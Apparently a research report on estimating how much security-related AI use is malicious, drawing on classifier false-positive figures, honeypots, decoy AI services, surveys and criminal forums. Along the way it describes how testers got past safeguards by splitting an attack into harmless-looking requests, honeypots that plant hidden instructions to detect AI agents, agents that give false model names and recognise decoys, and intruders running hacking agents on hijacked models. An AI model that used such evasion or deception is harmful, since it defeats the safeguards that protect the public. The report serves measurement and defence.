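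The false positive rate can vary widely depending on its definition. If a classifier blocks 3% of 9,000 purely defensive sessions and 95% of 900 legitimate penetration tests, it blocks 1,125 legitimate sessions in total. Its false positive rate is 3% by Anthropic's definition, but 11% as a share of all legitimate sessions.

The grader can also make mistakes that more data would not correct. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided an attack into requests that were individually defensive or educational, such as fixes, worked examples and small utilities, and had never shown Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. A grader reading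 Fable 5.1's part of the work might well correctly describe the content as purely defensive but miss its purpose, so a real attacker who worked this way would count as a defender in the sample.

Anthropic ran a similar test on vulnerability finding, using traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out and a model had graded. It separated searches in source code, which it says are more likely to come from defenders, from searches in compiled binaries, the finished programs that users install. A program's developers have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary, so the distinction is a reasonable clue about intent. However, some legitimate researchers also lack the source code, and people who take malware apart nearly always work from binaries. Fable 5.1 allows searches in source code and blocks searches in binaries, a change Anthropic had already made for Claude Opus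 5. For both models, Anthropic reports lower block rates on defensive searches than for Fable 5, but it does not report how many of the people searching binaries were attackers.

Anthropic tested the new safeguards on past sessions with older models, so users could not react to the new blocks, and the results may not match live use. In live use, a blocked developer may rephrase the request and trigger more blocks, or switch to another company's model. Attackers may also react, probably with more persistence.

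Data retention rules also affect which traffic can be sampled. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. A random sample could usefully be drawn from this traffic. With Fable 5.1, however, the company began to let eligible business customers opt out of retention, and it is introducing a system in which enterprises store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. If 600,000 out of a million security sessions came from such customers and none of those were malicious, 1,000 malicious sessions would make up 0.1% of the whole but 0.25% of what Anthropic could sample. If a thief used one of those customers' keys, the sample would miss the thief's sessions, which would lower the estimate.

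Verified access can also raise the malicious share of ordinary traffic by moving legitimate users elsewhere. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that do security work to a recently expanded programme for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. If 10 of 1,000 security sessions on Fable are malicious and 400 of the legitimate ones move to Mythos, the malicious share on Fable rises from 1% to 1.7% with no new attackers.

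### Fallback in under 5% of sessions

The most widely repeated traffic figure comes from the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Two days later, *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026), published by SecurityBrief US, quoted several people in the security industry. Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", and that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often than that in his company's tests.

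Anthropic had not reported a false positive rate. As The Hacker News noted, the figure covers every fallback, including correct ones, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption but doesn't measure mistakes. It also covers more than security, because Fable 5 fell back on cybersecurity requests, most biology and chemistry requests, and suspected attempts to copy the model through distillation. The total would count a session in which a student asked about cell division the same as one in which a criminal asked for an exploit.

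Khera's experience is compatible with the figure because the denominator is all sessions. Suppose 50,000 of a million sessions are about security. If 40,000 sessions involve a fallback, and 25,000 of those are security sessions, the overall rate is 4% but half of all security sessions are interrupted. A security company would notice far more fallbacks than a firm that uses the model to write marketing copy, which might see none.

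Such rates can also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of how often the safeguards refuse harmless exam questions, warns that its results for each subject are a snapshot, because the classifier can change while the model stays the same.

The rate of interruption also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. A session counts as interrupted if any request in it causes a fallback. If each request had a 0.25% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a session of 20 requests would be interrupted about 4.9% of the time. Anthropic withdrew another safeguard within 48 hours, which would have quietly limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected that safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated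 in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic published the figure on launch day and attributed it to "early data", which probably came mostly from testing and early access. Those users were unlikely to include many criminals. Three days later, the company suspended the model in response to US export controls, so there was little time to replace the estimate with one based on use by the general public.

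Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the safeguards. The classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This must have raised the flag rate regardless of how many attackers were using the model, so anyone treating the rate as a sign of malicious use would have mistaken ordinary programming for an increase in attacks.

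The figure does put a weak limit on the base rate. Malicious sessions that the safeguards catch are part of the 5%, so they can't be more than 5% of all sessions. If the safeguards catch nearly all malicious sessions, the malicious share of all traffic in those subjects can't be much above 5%, and if they catch half, it could be up to 10%. This is of little use for security, because when only 5% of sessions concern security, a limit of 5% of all sessions would allow every one of them to be malicious. A tighter estimate requires correcting for both recall and the false positive rate.

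### What the later cuts imply

Anthropic has since made its security safeguards less sensitive, and the size of the cuts is more informative than the original figure. Anthropic describes the change in two ways in *Made with Fable 5.1*, which accompanied the model's release in September 2026: the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", and users of Claude Code, its coding agent, can expect around 60% fewer security interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported the per-session figure.

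The first figure counts only mistaken interventions, while the second counts all interventions, including correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 interventions had been correct and the new safeguards kept all 10. Removing 60% of the 90 mistakes would leave 46 interventions, a fall of 54%. For both figures to be exactly 60%, either almost none of the original interventions were correct or the new safeguards also stopped making many of the correct ones. The figures are too rough to distinguish 54% from 60%, and Anthropic may have measured only one of the two quantities and described it in two ways. Still, the figures fit best if the great majority of interventions on Claude Code users had been mistakes in Anthropic's sense of the word.

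Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, provides similar evidence. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene roughly 85% less than Fable 5's. Yet when Anthropic tested them on a collection of harmful examples, they caught nearly the same share as Fable 5's did.

| Model | Expected security interventions (Fable 5 = 100) | Share of Anthropic's harmful examples caught |
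|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100 | Used as the comparison |
| Opus 5 | About 15 | Nearly the same as Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | About 40 | All |

If Opus 5's safeguards intervene 15 times for every 100 times Fable 5's did, and still stop nearly everything harmful that Fable 5's stopped, then at most about 15% of Fable 5's interventions were on harmful requests. The share from malicious users should be lower, because the harmful examples include high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing.

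This is probably the most informative inference the published traffic figures allow, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic's examples may be more blatant than real attackers' requests, so the new safeguards could be missing attackers the old ones caught. Anthropic also stopped blocking searches for flaws in source code. Attackers run these searches too, so if 10 of the 85 abandoned interventions had stopped attackers from doing so, the precision could have been 25%. Finally, both percentages are expectations Anthropic stated at release.

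The 15% and the launch figure together give a rough upper limit. If safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and at most 15% of the security interruptions concerned harmful requests, then the safeguards caught harmful security requests in fewer than 0.75% of all sessions. This assumes that attackers trigger at least as many interventions per interrupted session as other users do, which seems likely. But if security sessions made up 5% of all sessions, 0.75% of all sessions would still be 15% of security sessions. The limit also excludes attackers whom the safeguards missed.

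The baseline for the cut is also uncertain. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5 in one place and with Fable 5 at launch in another, and the July classifier came between the two. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60, which is only 40% below the level at launch. The 85% for Opus 5 is separate from another 85% that Anthropic published in the same period, which is the reduction in how often Fable's biology safeguards respond to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Anthropic achieved that reduction by writing more detailed rules about which biology requests are harmless and retraining the classifier on them. The "less than 5% of sessions" figure included biology, so it too has been out of date since the summer.

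### Error rates on hard prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". It ran the tests without the additional safeguards used in its products, so the results also differ from what a user would experience.

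The warning matters because a score on such a test looks like a rate from ordinary use. A model might give an unsafe answer to one in 10,000 ordinary security requests. If OpenAI collected 500 requests that had caused trouble and the next model failed on 100 of them, the error rate on the test would be 20%, or 2,000 times the first model's rate in ordinary use. The 20% would be useful for comparing two models on the same requests, but it wouldn't show how often such requests arrive.

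OpenAI's jailbreak tests are even further from ordinary traffic. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write attacks, including many on cybersecurity, that would get past its earlier models' refusals. Every prompt in such a set is an attack by design, so the malicious share is 100%. In the multi-turn tests, the model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them would resist 100 in a row about 37% of the time. That is a fair test against an attacker who keeps trying, but the 63% failure rate is the share of attack series that succeed, not a share of traffic.

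The system card includes one large set of more ordinary work, a simulation with over 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. These flags concern the model's misbehaviour rather than the users', and OpenAI's own staff set the tasks. Astra is also more cautious with users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, and refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from them. A refusal rate for Astra would therefore depend partly on whom OpenAI already suspected, since it could refuse a request from one user and accept the same request from another.

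## Honeypots and decoy AI services

Threat reports and most traffic samples come from the companies that run the models. Researchers outside those companies can collect their own evidence with a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Ordinary users have no reason to visit one, so most of its visitors are at least suspicious.

An attack honeypot poses as an ordinary server, and its operators try to work out which attackers are AI agents. A decoy AI service is a honeypot that poses as an exposed or stolen AI model, and its operators read what intruders ask it to do. Neither directly measures the malicious share of security-related AI use, although the share of attackers that are AI agents, estimated from attack honeypots, is easy to mistake for it.

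### Telling agents from scripts and people

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a honeypot they built at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI. It imitated a poorly secured server that accepts remote logins over SSH. They ran it on ten internet addresses, gave it official-looking names, including one that suggested a defence ministry, and had it listed on search engines that hackers use.

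The researchers tested for AI in two steps. First, they hid instructions in the login message and in the output of common commands, such as a request to run a meaningless command called "cat8193". A script ignores such text, but an agent built on a language model may obey it. Second, they timed the replies, because a curious person might also obey. In laboratory tests, their own agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the text and type. Timing alone wouldn't distinguish agents from scripts, because most scripts answer just as fast.

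In about three months, the honeypot logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, meaning cases where the visitor obeyed a hidden instruction. In one of these cases, the researchers suspected the visitor was a person because the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed agents, which had also passed the timing test. The latest count, reported by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was more than 21 million attempts by early 2026, with the numbers of potential and confirmed agents unchanged.

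That is one confirmed agent per seven million attempts. The share would still be small if the honeypot missed most agents. If only one agent in 50 obeyed the hidden instructions, the 14 detections would represent 700 agents, or about 0.003% of attempts.

The choice between counting attempts and counting addresses matters more. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, while the busiest address on the dashboard had made 156,368 attempts, presumably with a script. If the average address made 400 attempts, the 21 million attempts would come from about 52,500 addresses. Seven addresses would be 0.013% of that total, 200 times the detections' share of attempts.

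Attackers may still be interested in agents even though more than four million attempts produced no new detections. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that hidden instructions are generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and warn that these instructions alert the agent to the trap. As models get better at ignoring hidden instructions, tests that rely on them will miss more agents.

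Later honeypots rely less on agents obeying hidden instructions. daily.dev summarises a 2026 experiment with a decoy website that contained such instructions but also checked for other signs of an agent. Within hours, it recorded 58 requests over 19 minutes from one visitor, who switched between tools, picked fake passwords out of the page's code and changed strategy partway through. This looks like an agent, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

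Pasquini and colleagues instead set traps that require the agent to write something. In one, a server offers login keys to visitors that name the AI model they run on and write short records justifying the request. Agents often gave false names, usually those of retired models, but in 89% of test runs they gave the true name at some point. When the name doesn't help identify the model, a classifier compares the writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

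These were laboratory runs, so they don't show how many real attackers use AI. But identifying the model would reveal which company, if any, might have a record of the attack.

### What intruders ask of a decoy AI service

Many organisations run AI models on their own machines with Ollama, a program that requires no password by default. Sysdig, a security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. A decoy can imitate one of these servers without running a model.

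The most detailed study is *OllamaDrama* by Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026). They ran four decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two on a commercial cloud and two on a university network, and logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked which software or models the server had. Another 19% went to the functions for running a model, and nearly all of these contained a prompt.

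| Type of prompt | Requests | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| "Ping", random strings and similar | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Repeating a word or number | 5,687 | 10.2% |
| Questions about the model or system | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1,536 | 2.8% |
| Memory tests, assistant personas, requests for earlier text, empty prompts | 493 | 0.9% |
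| Coding | 51 | 0.1% |
| Toxic requests, such as drug recipes | 19 | 0.03% |

Hardly any of these prompts are real work, and the table has no category for hacking. Most are probably tests of whether a model is present and roughly how good it is. An intruder who planned to use the model for hacking would start with the same tests and, after getting a canned reply, might leave before asking for anything else. The table therefore shows how people look for free AI but gives little evidence of what they do with it.

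The intruders did attack the decoys themselves. Some tried to read password files, and others tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. These attacks on an AI service would not count toward a base rate of malicious requests to AI systems, because the intruders were not asking a model for help.

Decoys that give better answers attract more real work. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, look like a powerful AI server. It held 500 replies saved from a real model and returned whichever fitted best. In a month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at AI, including 175 attempts to hijack the supposed model in the last week. Almost all the attacks were attempts to get free resources. One intruder wanted to process a microprocessor's documentation and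 another wanted an erotic novel. A third was sorting social media posts about new vulnerabilities, which either an attacker or a defender might do.

The clearest count of intruders' requests is older and comes from a stolen account. In June 2024, the cloud security company Permiso published a working key to an Amazon cloud account on GitHub, as if by accident, and recorded every prompt and reply. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that intruders tried the key within minutes. About six weeks later, one of them made over 75,000 successful model calls in two days. Almost all were sexual role-play, apparently from customers of a chatbot service running on the stolen account.

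Measured by number of requests, nearly all of that use was free computing and almost none was hacking. But almost all the requests came from a single address, so the result describes one business. If that business had sold hacking tools instead, the same decoy would have made it look as if intruders wanted AI almost entirely for hacking.

Some intruders use hijacked models for hacking. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, caught three operators connecting hacking or reverse-engineering agents to its decoys. One sent the full instructions for Strix, an AI agent for penetration testing, and directed it at a real French auction site. Another sent definitions for 150 hacking tools but named no target. The third supplied a persona with "maximum legal and administrative authorization" and a note in Chinese calling the task a capture-the-flag exercise,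 a hacking contest on practice machines. In June, Sysdig saw an intruder use an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool.

A Zenity Labs study of scanning during those months recorded more than 1,400 addresses, so the three operators would be about 0.2% of visitors. Most of the others were probably only checking what was there. If 30 visitors had sent real work, the three operators would be 10% of that group. Zenity doesn't report how many did, but its *Proof Over Prediction* describes several other intruders running ordinary AI workloads. One group had used up its paid credits and was using a decoy as a backup for a system of five agents.

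Whether these intruders' requests belong in the base rate depends on what they asked the AI to do. Someone who breaks into an AI server to write a novel has done something wrong, but the request isn't security-related, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The Strix operator's requests belong in both, unless the auction site had agreed to the test. A student who uses someone else's server without permission to practise on a legal target is harder to classify. A careful study would record separately whether the user had permission to use the AI service and permission to attack the target.

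### The share of attacks that use AI

Suppose an attack honeypot shows that 1% of attacks use AI. It would be easy to conclude that about 1% of security-related AI use is malicious, but that is a different share. The honeypot starts with attacks and looks for AI among them, while the base rate starts with AI use and looks for attacks. Getting from one to the other requires the total number of attacks and the amount of legitimate use. If there are N attacks in a month, a share a of them use AI, each of those takes s sessions, and legitimate users have L security sessions, then

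malicious share of sessions = aNs / (aNs + L)

The results below all assume that 1% of attacks use AI and that each of these takes one session.

| Attacks per month | Attacks using AI | Legitimate AI security sessions | Malicious share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | 9% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |

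All the numbers are invented, but the uncertainty about attack volume is at least this large, because the volume depends on what counts as an attack. Palisade's honeypot counts each attempt to interact with the server, so a script that tries thousands of passwords adds thousands of attempts. An incident response company would count the same activity as one intrusion, or not count it at all if every password failed.

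The two shares can also move independently. If attacks by old-fashioned scripts double, the share of attacks that use AI falls by almost half, but the malicious share of AI use stays the same. The shares can even move in opposite directions. Suppose that in a year, attacks using AI rise from 1,000 to 10,000 out of 100,000, while legitimate AI sessions rise from 1 million to 20 million. The share of attacks that use AI grows from 1% to 10%, but the malicious share of AI sessions falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

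The number of sessions per attack is also hard to estimate. One attacker might need 50 sessions to break into a single company, while another might use one session to write a scanner and run it against a million servers. A honeypot would record that scanner as an ordinary script, because it doesn't use AI when it runs.

A tiny share of attempts can still be a large number of attacks. Palisade recorded 14 potential agents on ten addresses in a little over a year, or roughly one per address per year. If ten million servers attracted agents at the same rate, they would receive about ten million attempts a year. The number of malicious sessions could be far smaller, because one agent may try thousands of servers in a session.

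### What honeypots miss and overcount

An attacker who has already chosen a victim has little reason to visit a decoy elsewhere on the internet. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their honeypot captures only a small subset of attacks and may miss the more sophisticated methods used on better-protected targets. It is designed to detect autonomous agents, so it doesn't detect people who use AI for advice or to write code. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that honeypots can't detect AI used entirely offline, for example to write malware. Since Google's analysts mostly see attackers use AI for research and troubleshooting, attack honeypots probably miss most malicious use.

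Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% without the list. People seem easier to fool. In the largest study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues found, all 120 professional testers interacted extensively with decoys inside a network, even those who knew decoys were present. But attackers can add the list of signs to an agent's prompt, so decoys may not stay effective.

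Decoy AI services have a related problem, because some tools check for signs of a decoy or of logging. By the third week of the Raspberry Pi experiment, a scanning tool had added simple abstract questions that a canned reply would get wrong. Permiso found that a popular program for sharing stolen keys checks whether each key's account logs prompts and, by default, skips accounts that do. Permiso's sample may therefore have excluded the more careful resellers.

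Selection can also raise the malicious share. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that some attackers avoid paid AI accounts because providers close accounts they link to malicious activity and because payments leave a trail. A security team with a company subscription has no such reason to look for an unguarded server. So the malicious share could be very high among users of a hijacked model even if it were tiny among paying customers.

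Mass scanning inflates the traffic totals. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, a single address sent 63,690 requests to one type of decoy, more than a fifth of everything the four decoys received. Zenity Labs saw one address send "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another send about 23,000 requests containing only "hello". TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, logged more than 91,000 attack sessions on a decoy AI system in about three months but found only two campaigns among them.

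The purpose of a scan is often unclear too. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) describes scanners that send the title question to every model they find, and thinks their operators want open models "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". According to IT Brew (2026), Bob Rudis of GreyNoise thinks a list of open models is valuable to brokers who sell access. If a broker ran the scan, the decoy would record the broker's scanner but not the eventual user.

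Elzer and colleagues caution that their traffic can't automatically be counted as malicious because it includes legitimate research scanners. Zenity Labs acknowledges the same problem but argues that most of its traffic was hostile, partly because threat databases had already flagged nine of the ten busiest source addresses. These flags are weak evidence of intent, since the databases may mainly reflect how much an address scans. None of the three operators who sent hacking or reverse-engineering agents had a flagged address.

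A visitor to a decoy may not know that the server belongs to someone else. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which somebody found a decoy and offered it to others as a free AI model. The decoy then received a real coding session, including file listings and the session's history. The programmer could well have been innocent, but most honeypot studies would have counted them as an intruder.

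### A study closer to the base rate

Decoys could be more useful for testing how many attackers an AI company catches. Researchers would put attack honeypots at randomly chosen addresses and give each visitor a copy of a document with a unique phrase in it. When an agent read the document, the phrase would enter its conversation with the model. If the model ran on a company's servers, the company could search its records for the phrases and report only the totals. The phrases should look like ordinary prose, because Pasquini and colleagues found that some agent software masks anything shaped like a password or key before the model reads it.

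Suppose a company finds 200 malicious sessions this way, and its safeguards had already flagged 120 of them. The safeguards' recall for these attackers would be 60%. If they had caught 3,000 malicious sessions that month, the full number would be about 5,000. Out of a million security sessions, that would be a base rate of 0.5%.

This estimate depends on the assumption that attackers who hit decoys are as easy to catch as other attackers. They probably aren't typical, because an agent that attacks random servers is blatant, while a person who asks for help with one piece of code may look like any other programmer. If the safeguards caught only 30% of all malicious sessions, there would be 10,000 malicious sessions, and the base rate would be 1%. The company would also have to remove researchers' agents from the 200, and it couldn't search sessions that it hadn't kept. Attackers who ran models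 on their own computers would not appear, but they are not among the company's users.

A decoy AI service could complement this by showing what people do with hijacked models, if it gave useful answers for long enough to reveal their purpose. Researchers would count operators as well as requests, so that one busy chatbot business couldn't dominate the result.

The main ethical problem is that a decoy with a working model would help attackers. If the Strix operator had found a working model, the researchers' server would have been directing an attack on the French auction site. Zenity Labs says it blocked the attempt in time. Permiso's decoy ran real models, and a small part of the role-play they generated involved the sexual exploitation of children. Amazon cut off the decoy's access about 35 hours after heavy use began. Such a study would need the provider's agreement, legal advice on illegal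 content and a rule for stopping a session before it harms anyone. Stopping early also means researchers learn less about what the intruder wanted.

Privacy is another limit. The operator with the capture-the-flag persona accidentally revealed a GitHub username, which Zenity Labs traced to an account that was probably the operator's. An innocent programmer who had found a "free" model could expose just as much, including an employer's code, without agreeing to take part in a study. Elzer and colleagues pseudonymised their data before releasing it, but prompts can identify people even without names or addresses.

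Researchers also have to observe attackers without attacking them. Some proposed honeypots plant files that run code on the attacker's computer, which could identify the agent with much more certainty. Pasquini and colleagues avoid this because it can amount to hacking back, which may be illegal, and because the computer might belong to another of the attacker's victims.

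## Surveys, criminal forums and counts of attackers and defenders

An estimate of the malicious share can also start with the people who send the requests. For each group, such as security staff, software developers or criminals, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

requests from a group = people × share using AI for security × security requests per user

Dividing attackers' requests by everyone's requests gives the malicious share of requests. The same calculation with accounts per user instead of requests per user gives the malicious share of accounts. An outsider can make these estimates without seeing any provider's records, but attackers rarely answer surveys, and errors in the inputs multiply.

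### Security staff and bug hunters

The largest recent survey of defenders is *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) by ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals. The online survey ran in July and August 2025 and had 16,029 respondents, all responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. Of these, 28% had already integrated AI security tools into their operations, 19% were testing them and 22% were in an early stage of evaluation. A smaller survey of 436 people, published in July 2025 (ISC2, 2025), found that 30% already used such tools.

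Both surveys cover AI security tools, but the estimate depends on how many defenders use language models. An analyst who pastes a suspicious script into ChatGPT may work for a company that has no AI security tool. Another may use an alarm system with built-in machine learning and never send a request to a language model. The answers are also more than a year old, and AI coding agents have become much more common since then.

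A newer survey, ISC2 (2026), can't be used to estimate how many security professionals use AI, because it covered only those who already used it in their jobs (856 people, questioned in May 2026). It does give some idea of how heavily they use it. 48% spent less of their time on tasks without AI than a year before, and 63% spent more time checking what AI had produced, but neither figure can be converted into a number of requests.

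Surveys of bug hunters come closer, because respondents describe their own work. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 responses from hackers on its bug bounty platform, and 82% said they used AI in their hacking. In a survey by HackerOne, a similar platform, the figure was 70%, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure measures | Result |
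|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, July–August 2025 | 16,029 security staff | AI security tools integrated into operations | 28% |
| ISC2, published July 2025 | 436 security staff | Already using AI security tools | 30% |
| ISC2, May 2026 | 856 security staff who use AI | Nothing about adoption | 100% by design |
| HackerOne | Bug hunters | AI tools in their own workflow | 70% |
| Bugcrowd | Over 2,000 bug hunters | AI in their own hacking workflow | 82% |

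Adding bug hunters to the security staff as a separate group would count about half of Bugcrowd's respondents twice, because two-thirds hack part time and 81% of those part-timers work in a security-related field. Many bug hunters are also light users, since over 40% spend fewer than ten hours a week hacking.

People who choose to answer a survey about AI are probably keener on AI than those who don't. If half of security staff use AI, and 20% of users respond but only 10% of non-users do, the survey's estimate will be 67%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error comes from who responds.

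Many of these surveys also have a sponsor with something to sell. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, commissioned a survey of 1,540 people for its report *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of the respondents, 29% were executives and 47% were directors, managers or team leads. Only 8% were the operators, analysts and incident responders who do much of the daily work. Managers know what their company has bought, but they may not know what its analysts type into a chatbot.

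Wording can inflate a figure further. ISACA, an association for people in IT audit, governance and security, reported in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 90% of respondents believed employees in their organisation were using AI. Everyone at a company of 5,000 could answer yes because one person in marketing uses AI, so the 90% could describe workplaces where hardly anyone uses it for security.

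### Software developers

Developers probably outnumber security staff several times over, and part of their work concerns security. They ask AI models whether a login page is safe, how to fix a reported flaw or why a scanner flagged a library. If there were ten developers for every security analyst, and each developer asked two such questions a week while each analyst asked twenty, the two groups would ask the same number in total.

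The closest available data are indirect. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. In its data from leak-detection software, source code was the type of material that employees most often submitted to outside AI models. This suggests that employees use AI a lot for programming, but Verizon doesn't report how much of the code related to security, and the leak data cover only events that broke a company's rules.

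Verizon also found that 67% of the people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. This affects the account count, because one developer may have both a work account and a private one. A professional defender may also appear to a provider as an anonymous individual with a personal subscription, as many attackers do.

### What criminals write on forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most thorough study of attackers' own conversations. It uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A search for AI-related words found 97,895 discussion threads dated between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. The search words included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads have little to do with AI.

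Hughes and colleagues used software to group threads by subject. It found 11 AI-related topics, and they never saw more than 100 threads a month in them. The software left many threads ungrouped, including 43.7% of those on a set of boards devoted to AI, so the actual amount of discussion about AI was higher. The researchers then read more than 3,000 threads closely, and one researcher went through over 20,000 more.

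Research on criminal forums found much interest in AI but little use of it for hacking. Members who got useful code from AI mostly described using it for their ordinary jobs or hobby projects. The most common illicit uses were money-making schemes such as mass-produced blogs, social media bots and romance scams, which fall outside most definitions of a security request. Novices got little from AI because ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. A criminal who uses AI heavily may therefore send few or no malicious security requests.

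This changed somewhat in 2026. An additional sample up to July shows many forum members adopting Claude for coding from January, mainly for generic programming in support of illegal businesses. If requests are counted by purpose, these are malicious when they serve a plan to break into systems. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes a similar gradual adoption. Sophos' analysts found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, forum channels devoted to jailbreaks, and a known recruiter looking for an AI prompt engineer. Other forum members dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work writing malware.

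Thread counts are a poor measure of use. One thread may be a single advertisement or a debate among fifty people, and members who read without posting aren't counted. CrimeBB covers forums that are open to anyone, so it excludes invitation-only groups and most state activity. Attackers also have good reason not to post about methods that work.

Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI had transformed hacking, a market in tools, guides and services would have appeared on the forums, as it did with earlier innovations. That is a fair argument against a transformation, but it is much weaker evidence of how much AI is used, because someone who asks a chatbot to repair a broken script has nothing to sell. In one case in the study, talk and use seem to have moved in opposite directions. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers think may be because the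 methods had begun to work.

The researchers also tried to sort the threads with a language model, which marked 2,603 of them, or 2.7%, as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of those were irrelevant, and the finer labels were nearly always wrong. The researchers say that the selected threads, read on their own, would have given a "wholly misleading" picture compared with the random samples. The 2.7% is a share of threads that mention certain words, so it doesn't measure the share of criminals who use AI.

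### From incidents to attackers

Verizon's report covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. Nearly a hundred organisations contributed data, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers. The report counts incidents rather than attackers, so a single ransomware group may account for dozens of them. It leaves out attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. Verizon also uses the term "threat actor" broadly, applying it even to an employee who leaves confidential papers in the seat pocket of a plane.

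A rough conversion from incidents to attackers requires guessing what share of incidents the contributors saw and how many the average attacker caused. If they saw one incident in ten and the average attacker caused three, there were about 100,000 attackers. If they saw one in five and the average attacker caused eight, there were about 20,000. If they saw one in fifty and the average attacker caused three, there were about 500,000. This treats every incident as an attack, though some are employees' mistakes, and it leaves out people who ask an AI system for help with hacking but never cause an incident.

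We don't know how many of these attackers use AI. Verizon reports that the median threat actor sought AI help with 15 different attack techniques, and some with 40 or 50, but this figure covers only people already known to use AI. Like the ISC2 survey of AI users, it therefore can't show how common AI use is. It also doesn't independently confirm the study of 832 accounts, because Anthropic says that it published some of its results on banned accounts in Verizon's report.

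Investigators who start from an attack often can't tell whether AI was involved, because code looks much the same whoever or whatever wrote it. In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker who was using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. The operation produced nearly 80 modules, and the attacker later deployed ransomware. Sophos could establish AI's role only because the attacker had left the whole development system on a device its analysts could examine. Sophos says AI assistance leaves no visible trace in many incidents, so the true share of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove.

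Like most companies that publish such reports, Sophos benefits when the threat is large, and Hughes and colleagues complain that the industry tends to present small experiments as major trends. Sophos still seems credible on this point because it is admitting a limit of its own data, and the same report describes sceptical criminals and finds little evidence of entirely new kinds of attack.

### Attackers who run their own models

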